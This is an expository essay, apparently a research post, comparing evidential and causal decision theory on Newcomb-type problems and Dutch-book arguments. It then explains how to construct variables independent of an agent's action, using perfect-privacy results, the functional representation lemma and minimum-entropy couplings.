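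The causal reading came later, in a 1972 letter in which Robert Stalnaker suggested replacing P(s|a) with the probability of the conditional "if I did a, s would be the case". Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the idea in 1978. They called the evidential quantity an act's *value*, meaning how welcome the news of the act would be, and the causal quantity its *utility*, meaning how well the act serves the agent's goals. One difficulty with this version is that some of these conditionals may have no truth value. If nobody flips a coin, for example, it may be neither true nor false that it would have landed heads.

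Brian Skyrms and David Lewis avoided the difficulty by building causation into the states. For Skyrms (1980), a state K is a full specification of the factors the agent can't influence. For Lewis (1981), it is a *dependency hypothesis*, a complete account of how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what it does. The student's three cases are rough dependency hypotheses. In both theories the utility of an act is

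Σ P(k) · E[U | A=a, K=k], summed over the states k.

This has the same form as the average of Stiennon's estimates, with K in place of Y. The theories differ only in the kind of independence the variable must have.

### A predictor that is right 99% of the time

The two readings lead to the same choice in the student's problem but not in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor is right with probability 0.99 whether the agent takes one box or both. Whether the prediction is correct is then statistically independent of the act, however likely the agent is to take one box. If we use the prediction's correctness for the columns of the decision table, with payoffs in dollars, one-boxing has a much higher expected payoff.

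| | Prediction correct (0.99) | Prediction wrong (0.01) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 1,000,000 | 0 | 990,000 |
| Take both boxes | 1,000 | 1,001,000 | 11,000 |

Alternatively, we can use "the opaque box is full", which has some probability q.

| | Box full (q) | Box empty (1 − q) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,000,000q |
| Take both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000q + 1,000 |

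The second table contains the same four outcomes, with the two in the bottom row swapped. Two-boxing is now better by $1,000 whatever q is.

The predictor filled or emptied the opaque box before the agent chose, so the act has no influence on the box's contents. The contents are still statistically dependent on the act, since the box is full with probability 0.99 if the agent takes one box and 0.01 if it takes both. Whether the prediction is correct is statistically independent of the act, because the prediction is correct with probability 0.99 whichever act the agent chooses. But it does depend causally on the act. If the box is already full, taking one box makes the prediction right and taking both makes it wrong.

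If the agent gives one-boxing a probability p, then q = 0.99p + 0.01(1 − p) = 0.01 + 0.98p. At p = 0.5, the second table gives $500,000 for one box and $501,000 for two. As estimates of E[U | A=a], the first is $490,000 too low and the second is $490,000 too high. Stiennon's method rules out the variable used in this table because it is not statistically independent of the act. The method allows the variable "the prediction is correct", and with that variable its estimates average to the evidential values of $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two. If the predictor were more accurate about one act than the other, the agent would need a different variable. A causal decision theorist can accept this calculation and still object that it estimates the wrong quantity.

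### Which value the agent should want

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* reports that more than fifty years of debate have produced no consensus on Newcomb's problem. The main argument for one-boxing is that one-boxers nearly always end up richer. Defenders of two-boxing reply that one-boxers were offered more money. Similarly, business-class passengers are richer on average than economy passengers, but buying a business-class ticket doesn't make anyone rich. Some causal theorists grant that it would be rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the predictor makes its prediction, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains how they can still regard the act of one-boxing as irrational.

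In the textbook's argument for two-boxing, a friend can see inside the opaque box and has agreed to signal which choice is better. The friend will signal "both" whether the box is full or empty, so the agent knows the advice without seeing the signal. Evidential and causal agents agree about all four cells of the second table, and both would take two boxes if they knew the contents. They disagree only about how to weight the columns when they don't know the contents.

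That difference puts the evidential agent at a disadvantage. In Skyrms's example, it refuses even a free look inside the box. If the predictor is just as accurate about agents who know the contents, the agent would also pay $100,000 to stop someone from revealing them. It expects $890,000 if it pays and takes one box, and about $11,000 if it doesn't pay.

Medical examples make the evidential value look worse. Suppose a gene causes both a desire to smoke and cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. A smoker has cancer with probability 0.8 and a non-smoker with probability 0.2. In the textbook's version, smoking adds 1 to the agent's utility and cancer subtracts 10.

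| | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | −9 | 1 |
| Don't smoke | −10 | 0 |

The evidential value of smoking is 0.8 · (−9) + 0.2 · 1 = −7, and that of not smoking is 0.2 · (−10) + 0.8 · 0 = −2. Here too, a variable meets Stiennon's condition. Its value is "match" if the agent both smokes and has cancer or neither smokes nor has cancer, and "mismatch" otherwise. A match has probability 0.8 whether or not the agent smokes, so the variable is statistically independent of smoking, and averaging over it again gives −7 and −2. An agent that relied on this variable would give up a harmless pleasure to avoid evidence of a gene that it already has or lacks.

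Evidential theorists reply that the agent usually knows more than the table assumes. *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing* (Vassend, 2022) describes how sophisticated versions of the theory condition on whatever links the act to the outcome. Once the agent knows whether it has the gene, it learns nothing further about cancer from smoking. Ellery Eells proposed in 1982 that the agent need not know its genes, because the gene works by producing an urge to smoke, which the agent can feel. If the agent takes the urge into account, the evidential value also favours smoking. Eells extended this to Newcomb's problem, where the agent's beliefs and desires cause both its choice and the prediction. An agent that knows its own beliefs and desires learns nothing about the prediction from its choice, and takes both boxes. The inductor-based agents that learn to two-box are an example, since they know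 the price that the predictor consults.

Some philosophers hold that a deliberating agent should always treat its acts as evidentially independent of the past. If so, evidential decision theory would never support one-boxing. Arif Ahmed rejects this view in *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. The best argument he finds for it concerns a gambling addict who has often given in to temptation. That history is evidence that the addict will gamble again, but it is no reason to gamble. Schwarz agrees with Ahmed in *A dutch book against CDT?* that this doesn't establish independence. An agent can treat the hypothesis that a reliable predictor foresaw one-boxing as evidence that the agent will one-box, without treating that hypothesis as a reason to one-box.

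Causal decision theory must also specify what to hold fixed. The post *Decision theory* points out that an agent using Pearl's interventions can choose which variable to set. If the agent sets its action, the prediction stays the same and two-boxing is better. If it sets the circuitry that produced the action, which the predictor also examined, or the output of the algorithm that it and the predictor both compute, the prediction changes too and one-boxing is better. Requiring a variable to be "causally independent of the choice" therefore settles Newcomb's problem only if we specify which of these counts as the choice.

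### Demski's argument from a sure loss

Abram Demski argues that an agent's counterfactual expectations should equal its conditional ones, whatever theory of causation it holds. His argument has four premises and uses a *Dutch book*, a series of bets that the agent accepts individually but that together guarantee it a loss.

1. The agent gives some act a positive probability, and its counterfactual expectation for a differs from E[U | A=a].
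2. Before choosing, the agent values bets by its ordinary probabilities. It therefore values a bet that applies only if it does a by what it expects conditional on a.
3. While choosing, it values everything by its counterfactual expectations, including any bet it can buy or sell as part of the choice.
4. The bets change neither the probability of a nor the agent's other beliefs.

Suppose a causal agent in the Newcomb problem above gives one-boxing a probability of 0.01. Then q = 0.0198, so its counterfactual expectation for one-boxing is $19,800, while its conditional expectation is $990,000. Shortly before the choice, a bookmaker offers it a ticket for $2,000. If the agent takes one box, the ticket pays the agent's winnings minus $19,800, and the agent owes the difference if this is negative. If it takes both, the ticket pays nothing. By premise 2, the agent values the ticket at 0.01 · (990,000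 − 19,800) = $9,702, so it pays the $2,000.

As the agent chooses, the bookmaker offers to buy the ticket back for $1,000. If the agent takes both boxes, the ticket is void. Supposing it takes one box, the agent now expects to win $19,800, so the ticket is also worth nothing. The agent therefore sells in either case and loses $1,000 overall, whatever it does and whatever the box contains. The agent learned nothing between the two trades, and the bookmaker used only estimates that the agent also had.

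Premise 1 allows the agent to be certain of its act. If the agent is sure that it will take both boxes, E[U | A=one box] is undefined and a ticket on one-boxing is worthless from the start. For two-boxing, q is 0.01, so the causal and evidential estimates are both $11,000. A causal theorist can therefore accept that the two estimates must agree for the act the agent takes, but deny that they must agree for any other act. Demski replies that realistic agents are rarely certain of what they will do.

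Whether the agent faces a sure loss also depends on the source of the uncertainty. Suppose a randomising device forces the agent to take one box in 1% of cases, and the agent controls its action only in the rest. It will plan to take both boxes and sell the ticket. But when the device takes over, the agent still holds the ticket, which then pays a great deal on average, so this agent has no sure loss. Demski answers that a decision theory is a standard for judging choices, including those of agents that don't follow it, and that by the causal standard, selling the ticket would still be better in the cases where the agent takes one box.

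Another reply is that an agent with foresight would refuse the first trade, since it can see that it will resell the ticket at half the price. Demski's earlier post, *Dutch-Booking CDT*, has a version in which foresight doesn't help. It uses *Death in Damascus*, a problem in which Death has predicted whether the agent will stay or run and is waiting in the predicted place. A causal agent that thinks it equally likely to do either gives itself a 50% chance of escaping. As part of its choice, it can pay 1 for a bet that pays 3 if it survives, which it values at 1.5. Once it has acted, it is confident that Death predicted the act, so it accepts 0.5 for promising to pay 3 if it survives. The two bets together cost it 0.5 whether it lives or dies. The bookmaker makes the second offer even if the agent declined the first, and the agent knows it will accept. By its causal estimates, it therefore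 expects to lose 0.5 from the bets if it takes the first one and 1 if it doesn't.

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) presents two related cases. In the first, the agent loses money on average through a single choice. The second extends this to a sure loss over two choices.

Schwarz defends causal decision theory against a similar case of Ahmed's by tracking how the agent's beliefs change as it deliberates. Pressing a button costs the agent $1 if a reliable predictor foresaw that it would press, and pays $1 if the predictor foresaw that it wouldn't. The agent can then bet that the prediction was right, gaining $0.50 if it was and losing $1.50 if it wasn't. An agent that presses and then bets loses $0.50 for certain. But as the agent becomes inclined not to press, it also becomes confident that the predictor foresaw this. Pressing then looks worse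 than not pressing and betting, which brings $0.50, so not pressing is stable. Pressing is stable in the same way, but it loses $0.50, so Schwarz prefers a causal theory that selects the best of the stable states. When the agent settles on one act, its causal and evidential estimates for that act agree, as Demski requires. Demski's first version applies in Death in Damascus, where the agent has no such act to settle on.

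The argument is also limited by the size of the loss, which is proportional to the probability of the act, other things equal. At a probability of one in a million, the bookmaker can extract almost nothing. The agent that would take the better of two actions only if cosmic rays had damaged its circuits is in this situation. Its conditional expectation is badly misleading, and the Dutch book gives it hardly any reason to adopt that expectation. A commenter on *Dutch-Booking CDT* added that a bet large enough to make such an agent choose the rare act deliberately would also break the link between the act and the damage. Demski proposed keeping the bets smaller than the difference in utility between the acts.

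Demski's *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* argues that counterfactual and conditional expectations should agree in real situations, but that an agent shouldn't calculate one from the other. The reason is a problem called *Troll Bridge*. Crossing a bridge is worth 10 and staying put is worth 0, but a troll will destroy the bridge, for a payoff of −10, if the agent crosses and its logic is inconsistent. An agent that reasons from conditionals can use Löb's theorem to prove that crossing leads to −10, so it never crosses, however confident it is in its logic. An agent whose counterfactual expectations don't have to follow that proof can cross, and the proof then fails. Demski had not yet worked out a theory that makes the two kinds of expectation agree in practice without requiring counterfactual expectations to follow such proofs. Stiennon's estimate is a conditional expectation, so statistical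 independence alone doesn't prevent this kind of failure.

### Whether an agent can have probabilities for its own acts

The definition of statistical independence uses P(A=a), so Stiennon's condition assumes that the agent has a probability for each of its acts. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi held that an agent should have no such probabilities while deliberating, a thesis known by Levi's phrase "deliberation crowds out prediction".

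In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) uses a betting argument to claim that an agent's probabilities for its own acts cannot function as probabilities in its deliberation, though he doesn't claim that they are incoherent. Suppose the agent prefers act a to act b, and someone offers it a bet that pays $10 if it does a. It can take the bet and then do a, so it gains at any price below $10, and its fair price is therefore $10. If fair prices measure probabilities, the agent is certain that it will do a. But Levi also holds that an agent can deliberate only among acts that it regards as serious possibilities. Then b would not be an option, and a theory of rational choice would have nothing to rule out. Spohn likewise argued that probabilities for one's own acts have no useful role in deliberation.

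In *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?* (2002), Wlodek Rabinowicz disputed both arguments. One of his objections is that an agent's willingness to accept, as a package, a bet and doing *a* doesn't show what it would pay for the bet alone, and only that price measures how likely it thinks *a* is. Levi answers that an agent considering the bet alone is no longer deliberating about *a* but predicting it. The causal decision theorist James Joyce also thought Levi's model of how to measure belief was flawed, and added that agents need beliefs about their own acts to act freely.

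According to a reply quoted in *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019), Spohn and Levi are right that it would be absurd for an agent to favour an act because it is likely to perform it. But this can be prevented without abolishing the probabilities of acts, as long as an act's probability doesn't enter into its own expected utility. The evidential calculation above meets this condition, since $990,000 and $11,000 don't depend on p. The causal estimates do vary with p through q, although in Newcomb's problem the difference between them stays at $1,000. In Death in Damascus even the ranking varies, because the more likely the agent thinks it is to run, the better staying looks. A causal agent that deliberates as Schwarz describes therefore has a use for probabilities of its own acts.

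In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek objects that the thesis would leave gaps throughout an agent's beliefs. If a man is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq and believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq, he cannot assign a probability to her worrying, because that would fix the probability of his going. His probabilities would also vanish when he began to deliberate and reappear when he stopped, even if he had learned nothing. And people plainly do compare how likely they are to choose different options. For example, they judge that they are more likely to order red wine than a shot of petrol.

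Hájek also points out that the usual definition of independence doesn't apply when one of the probabilities is missing. In the Newcomb example, without a value for p the agent can say only that q lies between 0.01 and 0.99. Stiennon's condition on Y would be undefined in the same way. A partial repair is to require instead that Y have the same probabilities given each act. "The prediction is correct" meets this condition, which can be checked without p, because its probability is 0.99 given one-boxing and 0.99 given two-boxing. But the agent then needs a way to obtain conditional probabilities other than dividing by P(A=a), the definition that Hájek has long criticised. An agent built on a logical inductor isn't missing any of these probabilities, because the inductor assigns one to every sentence, including those about what the agent will do.

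Liu and Price defend the thesis by appealing to how people know their own minds. Someone who asks himself what he is about to do normally answers by considering what to do, not by gathering evidence about himself. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) also distinguishes predicting an action from deciding on it, using the example of a volunteer who lets neuroscientists implant a chip that controls his thoughts. When they tell him that they will send him for a walk at lunchtime, he predicts that he will walk, but he has not decided to.

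Vavova describes a version of the thesis in which the agent can have such predictions but would be irrational to take them into account when deciding. This version does not undermine Stiennon's construction, which needs probabilities for the acts only to remove whatever predicts the agent's choice from the agent's information.

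## How to construct an informative variable that is independent of the action

Stiennon treats this removal as a privacy problem. X is the data, the action A is a secret that X partly reveals, and the task is to release as much of X as possible without revealing anything about A. The name comes from *differential privacy*, a standard for publishing statistics that limits how much changing one person's record can affect the probability of any published result. Stiennon's condition is stricter because the probabilities of Y's values must be exactly the same for every action.

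Measuring how much Y releases requires one more quantity. The *entropy* of X,

H(X) = −Σ P(x) · log₂ P(x),

is the uncertainty about X in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads one time in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits. H(X|A) is the average uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows the action.

*Logical counterfactuals and differential privacy* asks for the Y that maximises I(X;Y|A), the information that Y gives about X to someone who knows the action, among all variables independent of A. (Stiennon later concluded that the method needs to maximise I(X;Y) instead.) The solution follows from an identity:

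H(X|A) = I(X;Y|A) + H(X|A,Y).

The left side does not depend on Y, so I(X;Y|A) is largest when H(X|A,Y) is zero, which means that A and Y together determine X.

The post asks for Y to be "a function of X and independent randomness". Read literally, this requirement often rules out a complete solution and sometimes rules out any useful Y. If Y may also depend on A, a complete solution always exists. Stiennon's own construction uses A, although the problem statement does not mention this.

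### Using only X and random noise

Suppose a Newcomb predictor fills the opaque box with probability 0.99 if the agent one-boxes and 0.10 if it two-boxes. The prediction is correct 99% of the time when the agent one-boxes and 90% of the time when it two-boxes, so whether the prediction is correct is no longer independent of the action.

Let X be the contents of the box, full or empty, and let Y be a noisy report of them. The report reads "full" with probability r if the box is full and probability s if it is empty. Then

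P(report reads "full" | one-box) = 0.99r + 0.01s,

P(report reads "full" | two-box) = 0.10r + 0.90s.

The difference is 0.89(r − s), which is zero only if r = s, and in that case the report is equally likely to read "full" whatever the box contains. The same calculation applies to each value of a report with more than two values, and to any two-valued X that depends on the action. So if Y depends only on such an X and noise, it is independent of the action only if it carries no information about X, and therefore none about utility.

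With a third value there is more room. Let X be the traffic on route a, with these probabilities:

| | Light | Moderate | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes route a | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Agent takes route b | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Light traffic is evidence that the agent takes route a, and heavy traffic is evidence that it takes route b. But moderate traffic has probability 0.3 whichever route the agent takes, so "the traffic is moderate" is independent of the route. It can still be informative about utility. Suppose route a has utility 10 in light traffic, 6 in moderate and 2 in heavy, with an average of 7.2. Learning that the traffic is moderate lowers the estimate to 6, and learning that it isn't raises the estimate to 7.71. Weighted by their probabilities, these estimates average to 0.3 · 6 + 0.7 · 7.71 ≈ 7.2.

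No other Y made from X and noise does better here. Let r(x) be the probability that Y takes some value y when X = x. The probability of y under route a minus its probability under route b is

0.3 · r(light) − 0.3 · r(heavy),

so Y must treat light and heavy traffic alike. The most it can release is whether the traffic is moderate. That amounts to 0.88 bits, while H(X|A) is 1.49 bits.

In general, independence requires the sum Σ r(x) · P(x|a) to be the same for every action a. With m actions this gives m − 1 equations, and with n values of X there are n unknowns. Setting every r(x) to the same number always solves the equations but reveals nothing about X. If X has more values than there are actions, the equations also have solutions in which r(x) varies. We can scale such a solution and add a constant to it, and it will still solve the equations, so we can always adjust it until every r(x)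 lies between 0 and 1. If we then set Y to 1 with probability r(x) and to 0 otherwise, Y is informative about X and independent of A.

If X has no more values than there are actions, a useful Y exists only when the probabilities happen to make enough of the equations redundant. For example, suppose the agent can also take the train, and the traffic probabilities are then 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The equations now force all three values of r(x) to be equal, so there is no longer a useful Y.

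A useful Y exists if and only if the matrix of probabilities P(a|x), with a row for each action and a column for each value of X, has linearly dependent columns. This means that some weighted sum of the columns is zero with weights that are not all zero. The condition goes back to work by Toby Berger and Raymond Yeung in 1989, and *Estimation Efficiency Under Privacy Constraints* (2017) calls it *weak independence*. Flavio Calmon and colleagues derive it differently in *Principal Inertia Components and Applications* (2017), using principal inertia components, which measure how strongly functions of one variable correlate with functions of another. They show that a useful Y exists if and only if the smallest component is zero. In effect, some function of X must vary but have the same average under every action, as "the traffic is moderate" does.

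In all of these results, any information about X counts as useful, but the agent needs information about utility. If route a had a utility of −4 in heavy traffic, its average utility would be 6 whether or not the traffic is moderate. The same Y would then not change the agent's estimate for route a.

A weaker notion of privacy than independence would not be enough for the agent. *Estimation Efficiency Under Privacy Constraints* measures privacy by the chance of guessing the secret, and points out that a release can leave this chance unchanged while still depending on the secret. Suppose the agent takes one action with probability 0.9, and observing Y changes that probability to either 0.8 or 1. An observer should guess that action whatever the value of Y, and will be right 90% of the time with or without Y. But Y depends on the action, so estimates that condition on Y can be biased.

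### How much the agent can release without using its action

*On Perfect Privacy and Maximal Correlation* (Rassouli and Gündüz, 2017) shows how to find the Y that maximises I(X;Y) while staying independent of a secret (here, the action), a condition it calls *perfect privacy*. Each value of Y gives the agent a probability distribution over X. Independence requires every action to be exactly as likely under that distribution as it was before Y was observed. The distributions that satisfy this form a polytope, a flat-sided shape with finitely many corners. Maximising I(X;Y) means leaving as little uncertainty about X as possible, and because entropy is concave, the best values of Y give distributions at the corners. A standard linear program then finds the best weights for the corners, subject to their weighted average equalling the original distribution of X.

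The worked example has two actions, and X has four values with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The first action has probability 0.3, 0.8, 0.5 or 0.4, depending on X, and 0.4625 overall. The polytope has four corners, and the best Y uses three of them.

| | Probability | X=1 | X=2 | X=3 | X=4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y=1 | 0.698 | 0.675 | 0.325 | 0 | 0 |
| Y=2 | 0.154 | 0.188 | 0 | 0.812 | 0 |
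| Y=3 | 0.148 | 0 | 0.156 | 0 | 0.844 |

The agent reports Y=2 whenever X is 3, and Y=3 whenever X is 4. When X is 1 or 2, it usually reports Y=1, and otherwise reports 2 or 3. Each value of Y narrows X down to two possibilities, weighted so that the first action keeps its probability of 0.4625. For Y=1, this probability is 0.675 · 0.3 + 0.325 · 0.8. Y provides 0.91 of the 1.75 bits of information in X.

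If two values of X give the same probabilities for the actions, Y can distinguish between them while staying independent of the action. Rassouli and Gündüz prove that the best Y always releases at least the information available in this way, and it often releases more. In the traffic example, no two values of X give the same probabilities for the actions, but "the traffic is moderate" still releases 0.88 bits.

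When X can take infinitely many values, whether the agent can construct a useful Y depends on how X is distributed under each action. Suppose X is uniform between 0 and 1 under one action and uniform between 0 and 2 under the other. The digits of X after the decimal point have the same distribution under both actions, so the agent can include as many of them in Y as it likes. But if A and X are correlated and jointly Gaussian (they follow a two-dimensional bell curve), Rassouli and Gündüz prove that the agent cannot construct a useful Y from X and noise alone.

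They also show that the Gaussian problem becomes solvable if Y may be computed from A as well as X. One solution is to let Y be X minus the best prediction of X from A. In a Gaussian distribution, this Y is independent of A, and adding the prediction back recovers X exactly.

### Using the action as well

The same thing is possible for any distribution. For any A and X, there is a variable Y, independent of A, such that X is a function of A and Y. Information theorists call this result the *functional representation lemma*. Li and El Gamal (2017), in *Strong Functional Representation Lemma and Applications to Coding Theorems*, trace its use in the theory of communication networks to early work by Hajek and Pursley on sending messages to several receivers at once.

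The proof is short when A and X have finitely many values. For each action a, we divide the interval from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each value x of X, with length P(x|a). Once A and X have taken values a and x, we pick Y uniformly at random from the segment for x in the interval for a. Given a, Y falls in each segment with probability equal to the segment's length and is uniform within it, so Y is uniform on the whole interval. This is true for every action, so Y is independent of A. Anyone who knows a and Y can recover X by checking which segment of the interval for a contains Y.

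Finitely many values of Y are enough. If we mark on a single line all the points where any action's segments meet, X is constant for each action between two neighbouring marks, so we only need to know which piece Y falls in. With m actions and n values of X, there are at most m(n − 1) marks and so at most m(n − 1) + 1 pieces.

Each piece specifies one value of X for every action. In the traffic example, one piece might specify light traffic if the agent takes route a and moderate traffic if it takes route b. A *coupling* pairs up the values of X in this way while keeping the probabilities under each action fixed. Every Y that meets the lemma's conditions defines a coupling, and every coupling defines such a Y.

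The traffic probabilities allow a simple coupling. Let Y equal X if the agent takes route a, and X with light and heavy swapped if the agent takes route b. Y then has probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on either route, and Y and the route together determine the traffic. Y provides all 1.49 bits of H(X|A), compared with the 0.88 bits available from X and noise alone.

The drawback is that nobody can compute this Y from X alone. An agent that sees light traffic must also know its route to tell whether Y is "light" or "heavy". A company that publishes a disguised version of its data can look up the secret, but an agent that is still deciding has no settled action to look up. It can at most have a probability for each value of Y, based on what it expects to do.

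### Stiennon's construction on a Newcomb predictor

*Logical counterfactuals and differential privacy* builds Y one value at a time. It begins with a table of the probabilities P(x|a) and repeats three steps until nothing is left in the table:

1. Find the smallest non-zero probability remaining anywhere in the table. Call it p, and suppose it belongs to the value x under the action a.
2. For each other action, choose any value of X that still has some probability left under that action.
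3. Make a new value of Y that pairs x under a with the chosen values under the other actions. Give it probability p, and subtract p from each of the table entries it used.

Step 3 never subtracts more than an entry contains, because p is the smallest entry left. Each round subtracts the same total from every action, so every action's entries are used up in the same round. Each round also reduces at least one entry to zero, so the process must end. The last round reduces one entry to zero for every action, so there are at most m(n − 1) + 1 rounds, the same as the number of pieces in the proof of the lemma.

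For the predictor that fills the box with probability 0.99 or 0.10, the table begins with 0.99 (full) and 0.01 (empty) for one-boxing, and 0.10 (full) and 0.90 (empty) for two-boxing. The smallest entry is 0.01, for an empty box under one-boxing. If we choose a full box for two-boxing, the first value of Y has probability 0.01 and means "empty if the agent one-boxes, full if it two-boxes".

This leaves 0.99 (full) for one-boxing, and 0.09 (full) and 0.90 (empty) for two-boxing. The smallest entry is now 0.09, and only a full box is left for one-boxing, so the second value of Y has probability 0.09 and represents a box that is full whichever action the agent takes. The remaining 0.90 (full) for one-boxing and 0.90 (empty) for two-boxing form the last value.

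| Value of Y | Probability | If the agent one-boxes | If the agent two-boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor right either way | 0.90 | Full: $1,000,000 | Empty: $1,000 |
| Box full either way | 0.09 | Full: $1,000,000 | Full: $1,001,000 |
| Predictor wrong either way | 0.01 | Empty: $0 | Full: $1,001,000 |

The probabilities in the table match the predictor's behaviour. If the agent one-boxes, the box is full with probability 0.90 + 0.09 = 0.99. If it two-boxes, the box is full with probability 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10.

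To check that Y is independent of the act, we need to see how its value comes from the act and the contents of the box. Two combinations settle it at once. If the agent one-boxes and the box is empty, the predictor is wrong either way, and if the agent two-boxes and the box is empty, the predictor is right either way. A full box leaves two possibilities, and a random draw decides between them:

- If the agent one-boxes, Y is "right either way" with probability 10/11 and "full either way" with probability 1/11.
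- If the agent two-boxes, Y is "full either way" with probability 9/10 and "wrong either way" with probability 1/10.

Given one-boxing, "right either way" has probability 0.99 · 10/11 = 0.90, "full either way" has probability 0.99 · 1/11 = 0.09, and "wrong either way" has probability 0.01. Given two-boxing, the probabilities are 0.90, 0.10 · 9/10 = 0.09 and 0.10 · 1/10 = 0.01, respectively. Each value of Y has the same probability under both acts, so learning Y gives the agent no information about its act.

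If we average the payoffs over Y, one-boxing is worth 0.99 · $1,000,000 = $990,000, and two-boxing is worth 0.90 · $1,000 + 0.10 · $1,001,000 = $101,000. These are the conditional expectations, as the unbiasedness proof requires, so a causal decision theorist will raise the same objection to them.

Different choices in step 2 give different variables. If the first value of Y pairs an empty box under one-boxing with an empty box under two-boxing, the procedure gives a variable with three values, under which the box is empty either way (probability 0.01), full either way (0.10), or full only if the agent one-boxes (0.89). This variable is also independent of the act and, together with the act, determines the contents of the box.

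### Building the variable inside a logical inductor

An agent based on a logical inductor has no source of randomness for the random draws, but it can use the inductor's own uncertainty instead. Stiennon does this with the same kind of self-referential sentence that produces unpredictable exploration. To pick out a portion p of the cases in which some statement holds, the agent writes a sentence that is true only if the statement holds and the inductor's price for that portion at stage k is below p. Traders at that stage push the price towards p for the same reason they push the exploration sentence's price towards ε.

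The resulting Y is only approximately independent of the action, and only under the stage-k beliefs conditional on the agent exploring. By stage n, the inductor can determine whether the self-referential sentences are true, so the agent can learn about Y. The inductor's stage-n prices for the values of Y are then the weights used to estimate the utility of an action that the agent doesn't expect to take.

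Stiennon lets X record which of a list of informative sentences are true, so the table grows very quickly with the length of the list. Twenty sentences give X about a million possible values, and with two actions the construction may need about two million values of Y. The stage-k inductor would also need a reasonable estimate of the utility of each action given each value of Y. In practice, an agent would want a Y with few values.

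### Variables with as little entropy as possible

*Entropic Causal Inference* (Kocaoglu et al., 2016) proposes a way to guess from data which of two variables causes the other. If A causes X, then X is a function of A and some outside influence that is independent of A. If X causes A, the roles are reversed. For each direction, the method finds the simplest outside influence, meaning the one with the lowest entropy, and then chooses the direction whose explanation is simpler overall. On a set of real cause-and-effect pairs, it did slightly better than the best existing methods.

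The outside influence meets the same conditions as Y in the functional representation lemma. Each of its values determines X for every action, and merging values that do so identically cannot raise its entropy. The simplest Y is therefore the lowest-entropy coupling of the distributions P(X|a). *Entropic Causality and Greedy Minimum Entropy Coupling* (2017) also uses this equivalence. Finding this coupling exactly is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm for it exists unless P = NP.

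Kocaoglu and colleagues therefore proposed a greedy algorithm that resembles Stiennon's procedure but begins with the largest probabilities. In each round it pairs the most likely remaining value of X under each action, and gives the pair the smallest of their probabilities. In the Newcomb example it first pairs a full box under one-boxing (0.99) with an empty box under two-boxing (0.90), which gives a value with probability 0.90. That leaves 0.09 (full) and 0.01 (empty) for one-boxing and 0.10 (full) for two-boxing, so the next values have probabilities 0.09 and 0.01. Stiennon's procedure finds the same three values, shown in the table above, in the opposite order.

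Their entropy is 0.52 bits, the lowest possible. With two acts and two states of the box, the coupling's only free parameter is the probability that the box is full whichever act the agent chooses, which must lie between 0.09 and 0.10. Entropy is concave in this parameter, so its minimum is at one end of that range. The other end, with probabilities 0.89, 0.10 and 0.01, has an entropy of 0.55 bits.

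On larger problems the greedy algorithm can miss the minimum, but not by much. Cicalese, Gargano and Vaccaro, in *Minimum-Entropy Couplings and their Applications* (2019), gave a different algorithm that comes within 1 bit of it for two distributions. Later work reviewed by Compton (2025), in *Efficient ε-approximate minimum-entropy couplings*, showed that the greedy algorithm comes within about 0.53 bits for two distributions and 1.22 bits for any number. Compton's own algorithm comes as close to the minimum as one likes, in time that grows as a power of the number n of values:

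n to the power O( m⁷ · 2⁶ᵐ · log⁴(1/ε) / ε² ),

where m is the number of distributions and ε the permitted error in bits. For an agent with two actions, the factor m⁷ · 2⁶ᵐ is already 524,288. The result settles the theoretical question of whether some error is unavoidable for efficient algorithms when m is fixed, but the greedy algorithm remains the one to use.

Compton also lists applications close to the agent's problem, such as *concept erasure*, which removes a sensitive attribute from data while keeping as much other information as possible.

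Low entropy makes Y easier to learn from, because the cases of each action are spread over fewer values of Y or concentrated on the common ones. But low entropy is not evidence that a coupling is correct. In the Newcomb example, the lowest-entropy coupling includes a 1% chance that the predictor would be wrong whichever act the agent chose. The data cannot confirm this or rule it out, because the agent never takes both acts on the same occasion.

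### Variables that leave little uncertainty about X

Li and El Gamal pursue a different goal. H(X|Y) measures how uncertain an agent that knows Y still is about X before it supposes any action. The smaller H(X|Y) is, the more information Y alone provides about X.

H(X|Y) is at least I(A;X), the information that X and the action A share. A and Y together determine X, so H(X|Y) equals I(A;X|Y). Because Y is independent of A, I(A;X|Y) equals the information that X and Y jointly contain about A, which is at least as much as X contains alone. H(X|Y) is also at most H(A), because someone who knows Y needs only the action to work out X.

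The *strong functional representation lemma* improves on the upper limit when there are many actions. Writing I for I(A;X), Li and El Gamal prove that some Y satisfies the conditions of the original lemma and also has

H(X|Y) ≤ I + log₂(I + 1) + 4.

They are interested in data compression. Suppose a sender knows A, and a receiver has to produce an X with the right probabilities given A. If both have access to the same Y beforehand, the sender needs to transmit only about H(X|Y) bits, so the message is shorter when Y is more informative about X.

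Their construction for a discrete X draws a random waiting time for each value x from an exponential distribution with mean 1, independently of the action. Y is the list of these waiting times. If the agent takes action a, the waiting time for each x is divided by P(x|a), and X is the value with the shortest result. Each divided waiting time is exponential with rate P(x|a), and the probability that it is the shortest is proportional to its rate. So X has the distribution P(x|a) for every action a. Because the waiting times in Y are the same whatever the agent does, two actions with similar probabilities for X will usually lead to the same X.

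Suppose an agent has about a million equally likely actions to choose from, so that H(A) is 20 bits, and X shares 3 bits with the action. The easy limit on H(X|Y) is 20 bits, and the lemma lowers it to 9. Li (2026), in *The Optimal Constant for One-Shot Channel Simulation and Strong Functional Representation Lemma*, proves the tighter bound

H(X|Y) < I + log₂(I + 2) + 1,

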